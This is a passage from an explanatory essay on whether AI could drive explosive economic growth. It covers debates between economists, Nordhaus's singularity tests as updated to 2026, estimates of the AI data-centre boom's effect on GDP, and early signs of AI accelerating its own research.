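| One great wave of inventions | People finished applying the inventions | Be an invention of similar importance | Some decades of faster growth |
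| Separate jumps | Most of the world had industrialised | Start another transition | A jump of unknown size, then steady growth |

More than one explanation could be true. Falling birth rates could have ended the last acceleration, and services or energy could limit the next one, because an obstacle that was unimportant at 3% growth may become important at 10%.

### Objections to explosive growth in general

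Benjamin Jones thinks people underestimate how extreme 30% annual growth would be. After 25 years, incomes would be roughly 1,000 times as high. The average American today is only about 100 times as rich as someone on the edge of starvation, so those 25 years would bring ten times the total gain in living standards so far. Davidson answered that much of humanity's past progress went into supporting more people instead of raising incomes. He compared ten years of 30% growth to the last century of progress. Jones agreed that a burst of about a decade was more plausible than sustained growth at that rate.

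Catch-up growth could supply some of the increase. Davidson points out that if everybody consumed as much as a person who spends $1 million a year, average world income would rise about 100-fold without any new kinds of product. Jones doubts that AI would cure the corruption, conflict and weak property rights that keep many countries poor. Davidson replies that AI could at least provide the skilled labour they lack. Davidson defines explosive growth in terms of GWP, so catch-up growth would count towards it, and the frontier would not have to advance as fast as GWP.

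The Foundation for American Innovation criticizes the growth models themselves, arguing that they produce explosive growth almost automatically because they assume that doubling the number of machines and AI workers doubles output. Growth could accelerate even if this assumption does not hold exactly. *Explosive growth from AI automation* calculates that, given the measured difficulty of finding new ideas, doubling these inputs would need to raise output by more than about 60%. But the foundation expects that, without a major breakthrough, the returns to research will fall towards zero, in which case the required increase would approach 100%.

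It also raises the question of who would buy all the output. If the owners of AI spent their income only on more machines, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. But GDP counts new machines as well as consumer goods, so output could keep growing as long as the owners wanted to build more machines. Davidson suggests that output used by AI systems and robots could grow by 30% a year for longer than output used by people. In that case, explosive growth might not raise human living standards as fast.

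According to the essay, AI will probably speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but a sustained rate of 30% a year is hard to imagine.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed checking economic statistics for early signs of a sharp acceleration in growth. If machines were becoming good enough substitutes for people to drive growth by themselves, the owners of machines should receive a growing share of income, and investment should shift towards computers and software. He tested six such signs and concluded that a sharp acceleration was not near.

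Trammell and Korinek report that extending his analysis to 2025 does not change this conclusion. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of the six tests and adds others. The table combines their findings.

| Nordhaus's test | Sign of an approaching acceleration | Recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution between machines and workers | Machines easily replace workers throughout the economy | Not yet |
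| Productivity growth | Rises | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Continues a gradual rise that began earlier |
| Capital compared with output | Rises faster and faster | Dropped by Stanford because the ratio might fall instead |
| Share of computers and software in capital | Rises | Rising; for equipment, back to the level of the early 2000s |
| Productivity growth that official figures miss | Rises | No regular estimates |

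In July 2026, the Stanford team found no decisive evidence of a transformation. It rated six of its 12 indicators as neutral, including growth in output, labour productivity and TFP. It rated four others as mild evidence and two as strong evidence.

The two strong ratings, for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in business assets, mean less than they appear to. The team compares each indicator with a range of outcomes that assumes its earlier trend stopped in 2010, so an indicator can get a strong rating just because an old trend continued. Both shares were already rising before companies began to use today's AI systems.

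### Data centres, productivity and AI research

AI has clearly affected investment. The economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on computers, other information equipment and software made up only 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth (Fortune, 2025). He added that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have produced about half as much growth in other sectors as the boom did.

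His later estimate of the effect, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), is much smaller. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to compare the economy's actual path with one without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports. The building boom had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Higher share prices also encouraged people to spend, which brought the total effect to about 0.6%.

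These gains come from spending on AI, and a boom in building anything else could have produced them too. The loop requires AI to raise output by doing useful work. Furman sees some signs of this but calls them "debatable and not large", and his simulation leaves them out.

American productivity growth has picked up since the 2010s, but AI probably does not explain most of the improvement. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI has had a small effect on productivity growth and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI. Most companies still use AI lightly or not at all. The think tank CSIS argues in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for how intensively businesses use their workers and equipment.

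Signs could appear earlier in AI research, because AI could speed up its own development before it affects the rest of the economy. In the 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek report that AI is starting to contribute to research and development, and that capital's share in AI research has been growing faster and faster. They also cite METR, a research group that tests AI systems, which found that the length of the tasks these systems can handle has doubled about every seven months. Two models of AI improving itself predict that machines could do nearly all research and development within several years, though Trammell and Korinek caution that parts of these models are speculative. The rising capital share shows that AI research relies more on computing power. It doesn't show that AI has replaced the researchers, and the length of the tasks doesn't measure how much faster research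 is moving.

These figures cannot show whether the loop would accelerate growth once AI did most of the work, because even the simple model of the loop predicts little extra growth while AI does only a modest share. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of AI that continues historical patterns, growth follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether it later explodes or falls back. Trammell and Korinek point out that if automated research starts the acceleration, there may be very little warning in economic statistics.

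The figures will become more useful for choosing between the explanations as AI does more. If AI multiplied research effort many times over and technology improved no faster, that would be strong evidence that ideas had become too hard to find or that experiments could not be sped up. If AI did most tasks in the economy and growth remained near 3%, the more likely causes would be the tasks still left to humans, energy or regulation. If growth kept rising as AI took over both research and production, that would support the view that a shortage of people had been holding it back.
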